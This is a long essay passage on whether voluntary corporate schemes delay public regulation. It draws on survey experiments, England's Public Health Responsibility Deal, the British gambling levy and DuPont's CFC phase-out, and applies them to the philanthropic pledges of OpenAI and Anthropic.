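Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, since a large membership makes a campaign easier to run. As the threat grew, firms cut their releases.

This supports the theory's claim that firms volunteer more when a law looks more likely. It doesn't show that the cuts stopped any law, or that they gave the public as much as a campaign would have. Growing membership is also an imperfect measure of the threat of legislation, because it may reflect wider public concern about pollution. A firm whose customers, neighbours and staff care about pollution has reasons to clean up even without that threat.

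The presence of a voluntary scheme where one might expect a law doesn't prove that the scheme pre-empted the law. In some schemes, the government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity if they meet environmental targets. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that these may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition makes a tax impossible. An observer who sees only a scheme and no tax can't tell whether the scheme prevented the tax or was adopted because the tax was already impossible.

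Survey experiments get round this problem, because the researchers decide at random who hears about the voluntary effort.

### Experiments on companies' promises

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a conservation society, helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation.

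The results for activists and officials are more worrying than the result for voters. A voter who loses interest does little harm to a campaign, but an activist may be running it and an official may be drafting the rule.

Voluntary action weakened demand for regulation most when every company in an industry joined, but each company would prefer that the others do the volunteering. In the invented example, four equal firms would each pay 7.5 to obey the law, or 2.5 for a quarter of the voluntary protection. If one refused, the other three could cover its share by paying about 3.3 each, which is still less than obeying the law would cost them. But if people notice the missing firm and conclude that the industry can't police itself, the same amount of protection will reduce demand for a law by less. The experiments imply that a safety fund from a single AI developer should weaken that demand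 less than a joint pledge by all the leading developers.

Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) suggests that firms may do good works to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that a costly rule is unnecessary. The usual explanation is that customers reward good works, but he notes that some evidence now suggests customers care mostly about price. His example is stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge and may have prevented a tax.

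*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a Swiss national referendum to study attitudes to how companies behave in other countries, and its main result, stated in the title, is similar. Rules on companies' conduct abroad protect people who have no vote in the country that makes them. People outside the United States are in much the same position when Congress considers a law on American AI developers.

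*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, by contrast, describes two studies which found that when companies announce they are adopting a practice, support for a law requiring it can increase, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. Voluntary action might reduce support because the private sector seems to be handling the problem, or increase it because the companies' action tells people that there is a problem.

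The two sets of results may differ because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about public rules much stricter than what the companies were doing, while the two later studies asked about laws that would make the companies' own practice compulsory. Someone who hears that every AI developer tests its models before release could consistently become keener on a law requiring such tests and less keen on a law that lets a regulator block the release. Nobody has compared the two kinds of law in one experiment on AI, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, voluntary action protects companies mainly from laws that go well beyond what they already do.

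### Nudges and the carbon tax

Six experiments from 2019 tested whether an easy remedy reduces support for an effective one. The easy remedy was a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, which enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The effective remedy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Some people could choose only whether to bring in the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later experiments everyone considered both policies, and the researchers varied which came first.

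Two of the experiments also used pension policies. The nudge enrolled workers in a savings plan by default, and the stronger remedy expanded the social security tax.

| People compared | Policy | Support for the policy without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge on offer, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 adults | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 adults, told of higher living costs | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% |
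| About 400 adults, told of higher living costs | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 adults, offered a pension nudge instead | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% |
| 409 adults | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 adults | Social security expansion | 59% | 41% |
| 321 policy-school alumni | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
| 320 policy-school alumni | Social security expansion | 64% | 54% |
| 379 adults | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

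Support fell in every row except the one where the nudge was unrelated to the climate, which suggests that people were not simply reluctant to back two policies at once. Four of the falls (the second and third rows and the last two) were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Across all the environmental experiments, the nudge lowered support for the tax by 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which most psychologists would call small to moderate.

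Just over half of the alumni had held a job in which they influenced public policy, yet the alumni rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, when the tax is actually more effective. Support fell significantly in both areas among those with policy experience.

In the last experiment, the researchers told one group that the nudge would have little effect because most emissions come from elsewhere. In that group, 72% supported the carbon tax, compared with 60% of those who had simply considered the nudge first. Support for the nudge hardly changed (79% against 82%). Telling people that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support for the carbon tax to 73%.

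So people can support both policies if they know how much each one does, which fits the argument that the harm comes from misjudging quality. This also suggests that a company, journalist or regulator who says plainly how little a voluntary measure does may remove most of its effect on demand for a law, without making anyone like the measure less. But people may also have overrated the nudge because they wanted an excuse to avoid a painful tax. A law on AI developers would cost most people little directly, so they would have less need for an excuse.

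The nudge in these experiments was a government policy, so the experiments are indirect evidence about companies. A company's gift might reassure people less, because they suspect its motives, as people suspected Gap's.

### When people feel they have done enough

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign, called setsuden, to save electricity. About four years later Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan. Half marked on a checklist which energy-saving steps they had taken during the campaign. The rest read a description of the campaign or nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) reports that people who had filled in the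 checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, whatever their politics.

Werfel then sent checklists to about 200 people from the groups that had not received one. Those who ticked the most boxes reduced their support for the tax the most from their earlier answers. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. People who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the drop was largest among those who cared most about the environment.

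*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived* (Werfel 2017), which draws on more than 14,000 participants, attributes the drop in support for the tax to a belief that enough progress had already been made. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose the tax, but the results were inconclusive. Only Anthropic earns moral credit from its fund, so an effect that depended on personal virtue would not carry over to companies. A belief that enough is being done could easily carry over, because it doesn't depend on who is acting. Werfel warned about celebrating every private-sector contribution, but his experiments tested only what people did at home.

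Later work on personal behaviour gives mixed results. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them read about how individuals can help the climate by saving energy and reducing waste. This lowered their support for climate policy in farming but had less effect on their support for policies to protect wildlife.

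By contrast, *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. The harm appeared only when people thought a policy's costs would fall on individuals rather than industry. Most proposed AI laws would not meet that condition because they put the costs on developers, but a tax on AI services that users had to pay would.

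Werfel's experiments and the nudge experiments measured support for the tax in the same sitting as the treatment, so they can't show whether support stays down. People may forget a company's promise within a week, or they may hear about it again every month, because companies, unlike researchers, repeat their good news. None of these experiments was about AI. To test the effect there, researchers could tell one group about a developer's safety fund, tell a second group about the fund and how much protection it could realistically buy, and tell a third group nothing. They could then ask everyone about a particular law, both immediately and some months later.

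### How volunteering can help a law along

Voluntary action can also make a law more likely, for reasons that the model of Maxwell and colleagues leaves out. The simplest is that it shows a safety measure is feasible. A trade association that calls a safety test unaffordable has a weaker case once one of its members runs the test on every product. Legislators can also write a better rule when they have an existing practice to copy, with known costs and problems. But companies will usually volunteer for the cheaper measures, so most of the evidence of feasibility will be about those.

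Voluntary spending also trains testers. If AI developers fund outside testing for several years, the testers will learn to recognize a careless evaluation, just as the nuclear industry's own inspectors knew what to look for in a control room. Some may go to work for a regulator, which would otherwise have trouble finding qualified staff. Testers also have a financial interest in compulsory testing, because it would bring them more customers. But those who depend on a few friendly developers may fear losing their work to a government laboratory, and the industry's critics may find that it pays the people who know most about it.

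The strongest of these reasons is probably the interest of firms that already comply. In a study of 33/50, an American programme of voluntary pollution cuts, Innes and Sam (2008) list the motives that economists have suggested for such cuts. Firms may want to deter activists from lobbying for tighter standards or, conversely, to bring about tighter standards that raise rivals' costs. They may also want to avoid legal liability or boycotts, or to face fewer inspections.

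One company could want both more and less regulation. Suppose a developer spends 30 a year on outside tests, while a rival spends nothing, charges less and takes 12 a year of the developer's profit. A law that requires both to spend 30 costs the developer nothing extra, and if it ends the rival's advantage, the developer recovers the 12, so it should support that law. A law that requires 50 would cost it another 20 to recover the same 12, so it should oppose that one. It breaks even at 42. The developer is sincere both when it asks for regulation and when it fights a stricter bill, and it is following its interest each time.

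This argument has the same limit as the evidence from surveys. A company that volunteers comes to support a law close to its own practice and oppose one far beyond it. Whether its contribution helps the public then depends on how much protection the public needs. If a required spend of 42 would be nearly enough, the volunteer is the law's strongest supporter. If the public needs a required spend of 80, the volunteer may do more to stop the necessary law than a company that gave nothing, since legislators find a responsible company's objections more convincing. A law that raises rivals' costs can also keep out newcomers, including careful ones, and leave the established firms with less competition.

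### When the threat recedes

In the model, the size of the firms' gift depends on the threat of a law. Suppose a campaign might fail to win the law, which is worth 100, and the firms will withdraw their offer if a campaign starts. If the chance of winning is 90%, the campaign is worth 90 minus its cost of 60, so the firms must offer 30 to prevent it. At 70% they need to offer only 10, and at 60% nothing, even though a campaign would still be more likely to win than lose.

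The same reasoning explains why voluntary action surges after disasters. If an accident convinces the public that a law would be worth 150 rather than 100, the firms must raise their offer to 90 to prevent a campaign that is sure to win. This is consistent with the timing of the chemical industry's code and the reactor operators' institute, which both followed disasters.

Once the law is off the agenda, the firms may stop paying for voluntary protection, and by then the public may be unable to go back to seeking a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 a year for ten years, a campaign to pass it would cost 60, and the firms promise protection worth 4 a year for the same period. The law would bring a net gain of 40, the same as the promise, so no campaign starts. If the firms stopped paying after three years, a law would still be worth 70 over the remaining years, and a campaign would be worthwhile.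 If they stop after four years, a law would be worth only 60, so a campaign would gain nothing, and the public is left with 16 instead of the 40 it expected. This strategy works only if people trust the promise at the start, and it isn't available to a company that pays the full sum on the first day into a fund it doesn't control.

A company can stop giving after a meeting of its directors, while repealing a law takes a vote that its supporters can contest. Laws are not permanent either, as Florida's cuts to its campaign against teenage smoking showed.

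The theory therefore predicts that AI developers will contribute more when a serious bill appears and less when it dies. The toxic-chemicals study is consistent with the first prediction, as is Baron and his colleagues' finding that companies' social spending follows social pressure. Neither shows that AI developers give to avoid regulation, because news of an accident makes a law more likely and also increases the credit for being careful, so a company that wants only admiration would give more too. The two motives would lead to different behavior when a bill fails while the public is still worried. A developer that then cuts its safety grants was probably paying to avoid the bill, while one that maintains them was probably paying for something it still gets, such as public approval, customers who want a secure product, or staff who want to work for a careful company.

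## Voluntary schemes that delayed public measures and self-interest that speeded them

Survey experiments measure opinions minutes after people read about a company's good works, but a law can take ten years or more to pass, so only the history of real industries can show whether a voluntary scheme delayed one. In England, drinks companies made health pledges while doctors and charities were asking for a minimum price for alcohol. British gambling companies decided for years how much to pay for research and treatment before the government charged them a levy. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, resisted limits on them and later supported an international phase-out.

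### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies, charities and public bodies promised to help people in England eat better, drink within guidelines, exercise more and stay healthy at work. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said such partnerships could secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", according to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. By April 2015, 781 organisations had signed up.

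*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) brings together the results of a government-funded evaluation of the deal by researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal and 11 of the 15 on its alcohol network. Participants said they joined to meet their social responsibility commitments, to improve their reputation and, to a lesser extent, to stave off regulation. The deal is therefore a fair example of what companies promise when they mostly want a better reputation.

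The researchers tried to measure how much the deal had achieved beyond what would have happened anyway by reading the plans that each organisation submitted. For the food pledges, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues found 312 planned actions (*Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, 2015). Two people rated each plan separately and called in a third if they disagreed. A new promise to put 10% more vegetables in a company's dishes by a fixed date would count as a likely result of the deal, but a statement that the company had been cutting calories for years would not.

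The raters judged that the deal had probably brought about 82 of the 312 actions (26%) and might have brought about another 116 (37%). Companies had already carried out or started the other 114. The share probably brought about by the deal was lower for physical activity (15%), alcohol (11%) and health at work (7%). Almost half the companies that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the raters did not credit the deal with any of those changes.

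These figures depend on the raters' judgement and on plans that companies wrote with little guidance. The raters took the plans at face value, so a company that presented old work as new would have made the deal look better than it was. Companies could also have undersold their efforts, though the researchers thought this unlikely. Participants gave similar accounts. One business participant said that 99% of the pledges would be things "people are doing, anyway".

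Most of the pledges offered information or education, which rarely changes what people eat or drink. According to Knai and colleagues, the best-supported ways to improve diet include pricing, restrictions on marketing and cuts in sugar. The pledges did not restrict marketing or set a specific target for sugar, and they mentioned price only for fruit and vegetables.

The drinks industry's best-known promise was to take a billion units of alcohol a year off the market by the end of 2015. (A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol.) It also promised health labels on more than 80% of products by December 2013. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (Hawkins and McCambridge, 2019) reports that evaluators found neither promise had been fully kept. The UK government's *Units of alcohol sold* statistics also counted changes from 2011, although the industry announced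 the details of the pledge only in March 2012, so any fall in sales during that first year would have counted towards the target. American food companies chose an early starting point too. Sixteen of them formed an alliance in October 2009, and its members promised to sell a trillion fewer calories by 2012 than in 2007, according to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*.

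The salt pledge is easier to compare with what came before, because national surveys had measured the salt in people's urine for years. From 2003 to 2010 the Food Standards Agency, an independent regulator, ran a salt-reduction programme with food companies. It was also voluntary, but the agency set the targets and checked progress, and ministers repeatedly threatened to make the targets compulsory. Average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year for men and 0.12 grams for women during that programme. Under the Responsibility Deal, which gave companies more say over targets, the yearly fall slowed to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 grams for women between 2011 and 2014.

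This is what the pre-emption model would predict when the threat of a law recedes. But the main series has only two surveys from after the deal began, and companies had probably made the easiest cuts first. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested another reason, that many people dislike unsalted food and that salt acts as a preservative. Britain's salt targets are still voluntary, according to *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026).

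### The minimum price for alcohol

Health groups wanted minimum unit pricing, a legal floor on the price of each unit of alcohol, more than any other public measure. The Scottish government consulted on it in 2008. The British government promised it for England in its alcohol strategy of March 2012, a year after the Responsibility Deal began, but abandoned it in the summer of 2013. Scotland's law took effect in May 2018, after the industry had delayed it for six years by fighting it in court. When Hawkins and McCambridge published their study in November 2019, they saw no sign that England would follow.

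Researchers interviewed 26 people, mostly officials, health campaigners and academics, about whether the deal had affected alcohol policy. Health campaigners said officials had not let them discuss price in the deal's meetings. Six health bodies refused to sign in 2011. The Royal College of Physicians' *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal* explains that the industry faced no firm targets and no penalties for missing its pledges. Groups that stayed out then found it harder to see ministers, who treated their refusal as hostile. They asked for a separate forum without industry members, but the government provided one only after the remaining health groups had resigned over the 2013 decision.

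Some health groups had joined because they thought their cooperation would help to secure a good alcohol strategy, including a minimum price. This suggests that the deal may have kept some likely supporters of a minimum price quiet for two years. It also took up the time of civil servants, who described it as the ministers' priority and so made it their own priority to make it work. The Institute of Alcohol Studies, a British research body, concluded in 2015 that the deal appeared to have obstructed better measures, according to Movendi International's *The truth about Britain's Public Health Responsibility Deal for Alcohol*.

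The deal can hardly have kept minimum pricing off the government's agenda, since ministers promised it a year later. This makes a simple account of delay less convincing. Hawkins and McCambridge found that the promise came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy, and that the health and interior ministries learned of it only at the last stage. The deal may therefore have hindered the policy after the promise, because the two ministries that would have to carry it out had no stake in it. That is plausible, but nobody in the study described the discussions that led to the 2013 decision.

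The governing party had also preferred partnership before it took office. In 2008 Lansley, then in opposition, set up a public health commission with large food and drink companies, chaired by a Unilever executive. One official who had long worked on alcohol recalled about four rounds of voluntary schemes under both main parties. Ministers who already favoured partnership might have dropped minimum pricing even without the Responsibility Deal. The interviews can't settle this, because they took place about five years after the decision and included no one from the industry.

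One health campaigner thought the deal had been worth trying because the industry could no longer claim that cooperation would have worked if health groups had taken part. A failed voluntary scheme can strengthen the case for a law, but only if somebody measures the failure. Some food companies also told journalists that they preferred regulation, because competitors who stayed out of the deal could gain an advantage.

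### The British gambling levy

The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers charge gambling companies a levy, but for almost twenty years companies chose how much to give. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion article on a Labour-supporting website, criticises that system for raising too little and being too close to the industry. Funding for research, education and treatment was about £6 million a year in the early days of the campaign against fixed-odds betting terminals, which are highly addictive gambling machines. The article claims that companies promoted "responsible gambling" to put the burden on gamblers instead of on addictive products. It says they spread this message largely through organisations willing to take their money, which helped give the impression that effective protection already existed.

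Companies later gave much more. Grainne Hurst, chief executive of the Betting and Gaming Council, an industry body, said its members had given over £170 million in four years, according to IBTimes UK's *Changes to UK Gambling Regulations Coming into Effect This April*. That is about £42 million a year. Most of the increase seems to have come while a levy was becoming more likely. The government began reviewing gambling law in 2020 and published its plans in 2023. This fits the theory that companies give more when a law threatens them. But the number of National Health Service (NHS) gambling clinics also grew, from one in 2013 to 15, so donors may instead have been responding to greater need.

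The levy came into force on 6 April 2025 and is charged as a percentage of a company's gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win. Online operators pay 1.1% (SBC News, 2025). *UK Government's 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators*, by the law firm CMS, lists lower rates of 0.5% for a middle group, 0.2% for bingo halls, adult gaming centres and racecourse bookmakers, and 0.1% for others, such as charity lotteries. The National Lottery pays nothing. CMS expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year by 2027, more than twice the yearly average of the voluntary payments.

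Companies no longer choose who gets the money. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, collects it, and public bodies decide how to spend it. Half goes to treatment through the NHS in England and its counterparts in Scotland and Wales. Another 30% goes to prevention, run by the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities in England and by the Scottish and Welsh governments in their own countries. The remaining 20% goes to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, according to a minister's December 2025 statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister expected a new centre coordinating that research to open in April 2026.

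In September 2025 the Gambling Commission sent operators separate levy invoices for their British and foreign business. The Commission explains that, after a review, it decided the levy covers only revenue from customers who are in Great Britain when they gamble. A company that breaks the payment rules could lose its licence, a penalty that no donor faced under the voluntary system.

The results reported so far are about funding, because distribution of the levy began only in 2026. The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* announced £7.9 million for prevention and treatment, including just over £1 million for the RCA Trust to expand counselling and rehabilitation, and £967,000 for Public Health Scotland to improve data. In England, LabourList complained that officials had turned down newer, independent charities for unspecified reasons while accepting charities with healthy reserves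 after years of industry funding. GamCare, a treatment and prevention charity that had received industry money, increased its reserves to £16 million in 2025/26, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026).

A charity can have good reasons to hold reserves when its main source of income is about to change, and an established treatment service may be the safest place to send new money. Still, levies do have the weakness raised in the complaint. By the time a levy starts, years of voluntary funding have already determined which charities have the staff, accounts and track record to win public grants.

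The voluntary payments didn't block every public measure. In 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals from £100 to £2, six years after campaigners held their first event in Parliament. The payments also kept some useful services going. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* says that protecting existing treatment and support services during the change to the levy is a priority.

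Whether the voluntary money was worth having depends on how long it delayed the levy, if at all. Suppose that the levy raises £100 million a year and that, without the voluntary money, there would have been none until the levy arrived. The £170 million that companies gave over four years would then make up for a delay of 1.7 years. If the delay was one year, treatment and research gained £70 million overall, and if it was three years, they lost £130 million. Critics would add that money a company controls is worth less than money it doesn't, which this calculation ignores.

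Nobody has shown how long the delay was. Successive governments had the legal power to charge a levy and did not use it. That could be because companies persuaded them that it was unnecessary, or because ministers disliked the idea from the start.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s as safer refrigerants than ammonia. In the early 1970s, scientists discovered that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Industry lobbied from the start of the controversy. DuPont and the industry's lobbying group, the Alliance for a Responsible CFC Policy, at first resisted limits but later supported an international agreement.

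In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require regulators to act on ozone even while the science was uncertain, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. In 1987 countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty to reduce CFC production. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase out CFCs, after what INSEAD (2026) describes as nearly two decades of wavering. Countries later tightened the treaty, and world CFC use eventually fell by almost 95%, according to Gareau's *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010).

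DuPont says it voluntarily committed to a phase-out because of a scientific panel's 1988 report, more than two years before the treaty required one. This is probably part of the truth, since the evidence had grown much stronger by then. But it doesn't explain why the company resisted limits for so many years after earlier research had pointed to a danger.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts more weight on DuPont's economic interests, along with the political effect of the ozone hole's discovery and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a new market for substitutes. Greenpeace's critique, *Du Pont*, argues that the industry used the treaty to protect its profits by continuing to sell obsolete chemicals in developing countries.

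An example with invented numbers shows how profit and the threat of regulation can work together. Suppose DuPont earns 10 a year from CFCs and has a substitute that costs more, so customers will buy it only if they can't get CFCs. A ban in the United States alone would cut DuPont's earnings to 8, because rivals elsewhere would keep selling CFCs, while a treaty banning CFCs worldwide would raise them to 25. DuPont would fight the American ban and support the treaty. If DuPont would earn only 9 under the treaty, it would prefer no rules at all, but it would still support the treaty once it thought an American ban was certain, because 9 is better than 8.

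In the first case, DuPont would support the treaty without any threat of a law. In the second, its support would look voluntary but depend entirely on that threat. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart unless they know the company's expected profits.

Gareau compared CFCs with methyl bromide, a pesticide that also damages the ozone layer. The same treaty covers both chemicals, so a general reluctance to cooperate can't explain why only the methyl bromide phase-out ran late. He argues that the CFC phase-out succeeded largely because producers could profit from replacing the chemicals, which made it a best-case scenario. But the comparison involves only two chemicals with different users, and methyl bromide's users may have found it harder to replace for reasons unrelated to producers' profits.

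DuPont's support for fast action was also limited. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Smith (1998) reports that many countries and firms completed the phase-out between 1988 and 1995, before that deadline, and that DuPont kept making CFCs during those years while it tried to introduce substitutes.

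DuPont made its promise in March 1988, after countries had signed the Montreal Protocol, so the promise can't have caused that first agreement, though the company's earlier shift may have helped. The promise could have sped up the later changes to the treaty. Falkner (2005) regards the 1987 agreement as only a partial solution and thinks those later changes mattered most. In a congressional hearing that Smith quotes, a speaker used DuPont's own conclusion that the protocol was inadequate to argue for ending production sooner. A warning from the largest producer was very strong support for lawmakers, and DuPont could not easily take it back when it wanted more time.

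### What these histories can prove

To say that a voluntary scheme delayed a law is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the scheme, which nobody can observe. The comparison is hardest when the government was reluctant to act anyway. Suppose that a willing government has a 20% chance of passing a law in any year and a reluctant one has a 2% chance. If a voluntary scheme halves those chances, we can work out how likely it is that ten years will pass without a law:

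| Government | Chance of no law in ten years if the scheme has no effect | Chance of no law in ten years if the scheme halves the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | 11% | 35% |
| Reluctant | 82% | 90% |

When a government is willing to legislate, ten years without a law is about three times as likely if the voluntary scheme had an effect as if it had none. When a government is reluctant, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the missing law is almost no evidence of the scheme's effect. The British governments that went through four rounds of voluntary alcohol schemes look reluctant. However, the promise of March 2012 shows that the government was briefly willing, so its change of mind in 2013 is the best place to look for the scheme's influence.

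Defenders of voluntary schemes can argue that a reluctant government would have offered nothing else, so the scheme was a stopgap that did not hold up stronger measures. The strength of that argument depends on what the scheme achieved. The gambling payments funded treatment that people used. The Responsibility Deal probably caused only a small fraction of the actions companies took under it, so the public gained little to make up for even a short delay.

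A scheme's terms are some evidence of its purpose. A genuine stopgap would normally have an end date, targets that outsiders can check, and a law that follows if companies miss them. The Food Standards Agency's salt programme came close to this, because ministers kept up the threat of compulsory targets. The Responsibility Deal on alcohol had no sanctions at all. But a scheme with weak terms may have delayed nothing, because no law was coming anyway, so the terms alone can't show whether it caused a delay.

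Records made at the time would be better evidence. If a department's papers showed that it had a draft law ready and shelved it because of the voluntary scheme, that would be strong evidence of delay. If they showed that ministers had rejected the law before companies offered anything, the scheme would look more like a stopgap. Company documents could show whether executives expected the scheme to postpone a law and by how long, as Philip Morris's internal plans did for its youth smoking campaign. These documents would show what the company intended, but not whether the plan worked.

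Comparing places could help measure the effect. Scotland is a poor comparison for England because it was already consulting on minimum pricing before the Responsibility Deal existed. The study comparing England with the Netherlands can't show what would have happened without a voluntary agreement, because both countries used them. A better test would follow many states or countries equally close to passing a law, some of which got a voluntary scheme for unrelated reasons, such as having a large company's headquarters. Even then, a company may lobby harder where it has its headquarters, and researchers would have to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the scheme.

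Researchers could start collecting evidence now on whether AI safety funds delay legislation. Before a developer announces a fund, researchers could record which bills have a majority, which officials support them and what the drafts require. They could then check whether legislators mention the fund when voting to postpone a bill, and whether the same bill moves faster in places where nobody has heard of the fund.

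## What AI developers have given and what they asked of lawmakers

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the public tens of billions of dollars since October 2025, and each has also called for new limits on AI. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that by 2 December 2026 the states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law. Nobody can yet say whether the promises delayed such a law, but the main terms of the gifts and much of what the companies wanted from Congress are public.

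### Promised, granted and paid

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a 26% stake in the business and promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including money for jobs and community programmes. Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, later wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He expected it to invest the $25 billion "in the years ahead" but did not name a final year.

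The foundation also announced $100 million for medical research in April. On 1 October it named 163 nonprofits that would share another $50 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The grants listed here come to about $280 million, a little over a quarter of the $1 billion. The foundation has probably made others, perhaps through its jobs programme. But only the medical and resilience grants count towards the $25 billion, and those listed here make up less than 1% of it. At $1 billion a year for those two causes alone, the foundation would need 25 years to give the $25 billion it promised.

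A slow start is forgivable in a new grantmaker. Taylor was still looking for an executive director when he wrote, and a foundation that rushed to give away $1 billion would probably waste some of it. Nonprofits may also receive grants in instalments, so they presumably have less in the bank than the amount announced.

Anthropic made a newer and larger promise in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Canelakes estimates that the first 5% was worth about $74 billion in November. When Anthropic announced the fund, it gave only examples of what the money might do, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* found no confirmed programmes with budgets or beneficiaries.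 The company had not disclosed the baseline, how it would calculate the milestones, or any ceiling on the stake.

Those missing details could greatly change the size of the gift. Suppose the baseline is 100, the company's value triples to 300, and Anthropic issues no new shares. If the board adds nothing, the fund keeps its 5%, worth 15. If the board adds 2% each time the value rises by half from the previous milestone (at 150 and 225), the fund has 9%, worth 27. If it adds 2% for every 50 above the baseline, the fund has 13%, worth 39. The announcement is compatible with all three outcomes.

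Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to public purposes. That figure includes shares the co-founders have pledged to give away and a programme in which Anthropic matches shares its employees pledge. About half the employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The seven co-founders' pledge is personal, so it should not count as a gift from the company.

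### Who controls the money

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, while Anthropic owns its fund outright, so on paper the foundation is more independent. But three of the five senior appointees Taylor announced came from OpenAI: Zaremba, who co-founded it, a former vice president, and an early member of the company. Another came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and the fifth is the finance chief.

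People who built the technology know many of its dangers, which is a good reason to hire them. They may be less willing to pay for research that embarrasses former colleagues. Taylor and Zaremba both say they want to fund independent evaluation of AI models. Outsiders could learn a lot from whether those evaluators test OpenAI's own models and publish unfavorable results.

The foundation gave up more control over its community grants. The 163 nonprofits can spend the money as they see fit and use any company's AI tools, or none. That is better than giving them free accounts, which would turn them into customers. But the foundation still chose the recipients, and looked for organisations exploring how AI could help their communities. A group that wanted to campaign against AI in public services would have been an odd fit. Some of the grantees are local newsrooms, which may one day have to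 report on OpenAI.

Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company, not a registered charity. The company says this lets it switch between forms of giving. It also exempts the fund from rules for charitable foundations. A private foundation in the United States generally has to distribute about 5% of its assets each year, and 5% of $74 billion would be $3.7 billion, but Anthropic's fund has no such minimum. Sultan and Shah report that the company planned to publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months, along with a report on progress towards its mission, so it may still commit to something similar.

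Anthropic owns the fund that will hold the donated shares, so Anthropic's shareholders in effect still own that 5% until the fund sells or gives away some of it. Donating the shares to an independent body would have cost them the full 5% immediately.

Anthropic said that none of the fund's shares would go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This limit is useful, but the company can still spend its ordinary income on politics, and the fund could make that easier. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. If the fund took over that work, the company would have $200 million free for other uses, including political campaigns.

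Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied to the announcement by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. That would end the company's control, but each American would get a little over $200, and few would spend it on detecting outbreaks or repairing a hospital's software.

At November's prices, a law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would reduce its fund by about $7 billion. A charity hoping for a grant might therefore keep quiet about the law without anyone at Anthropic asking it to.

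The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, so a developer that contributes loses most of its power to choose recipients. It can still claim some credit without owning the institution or sitting on its board. The project concerns alignment, the subject that AI companies already study most. Public control of the grants would not help neglected subjects, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, unless the government also chose to fund them.

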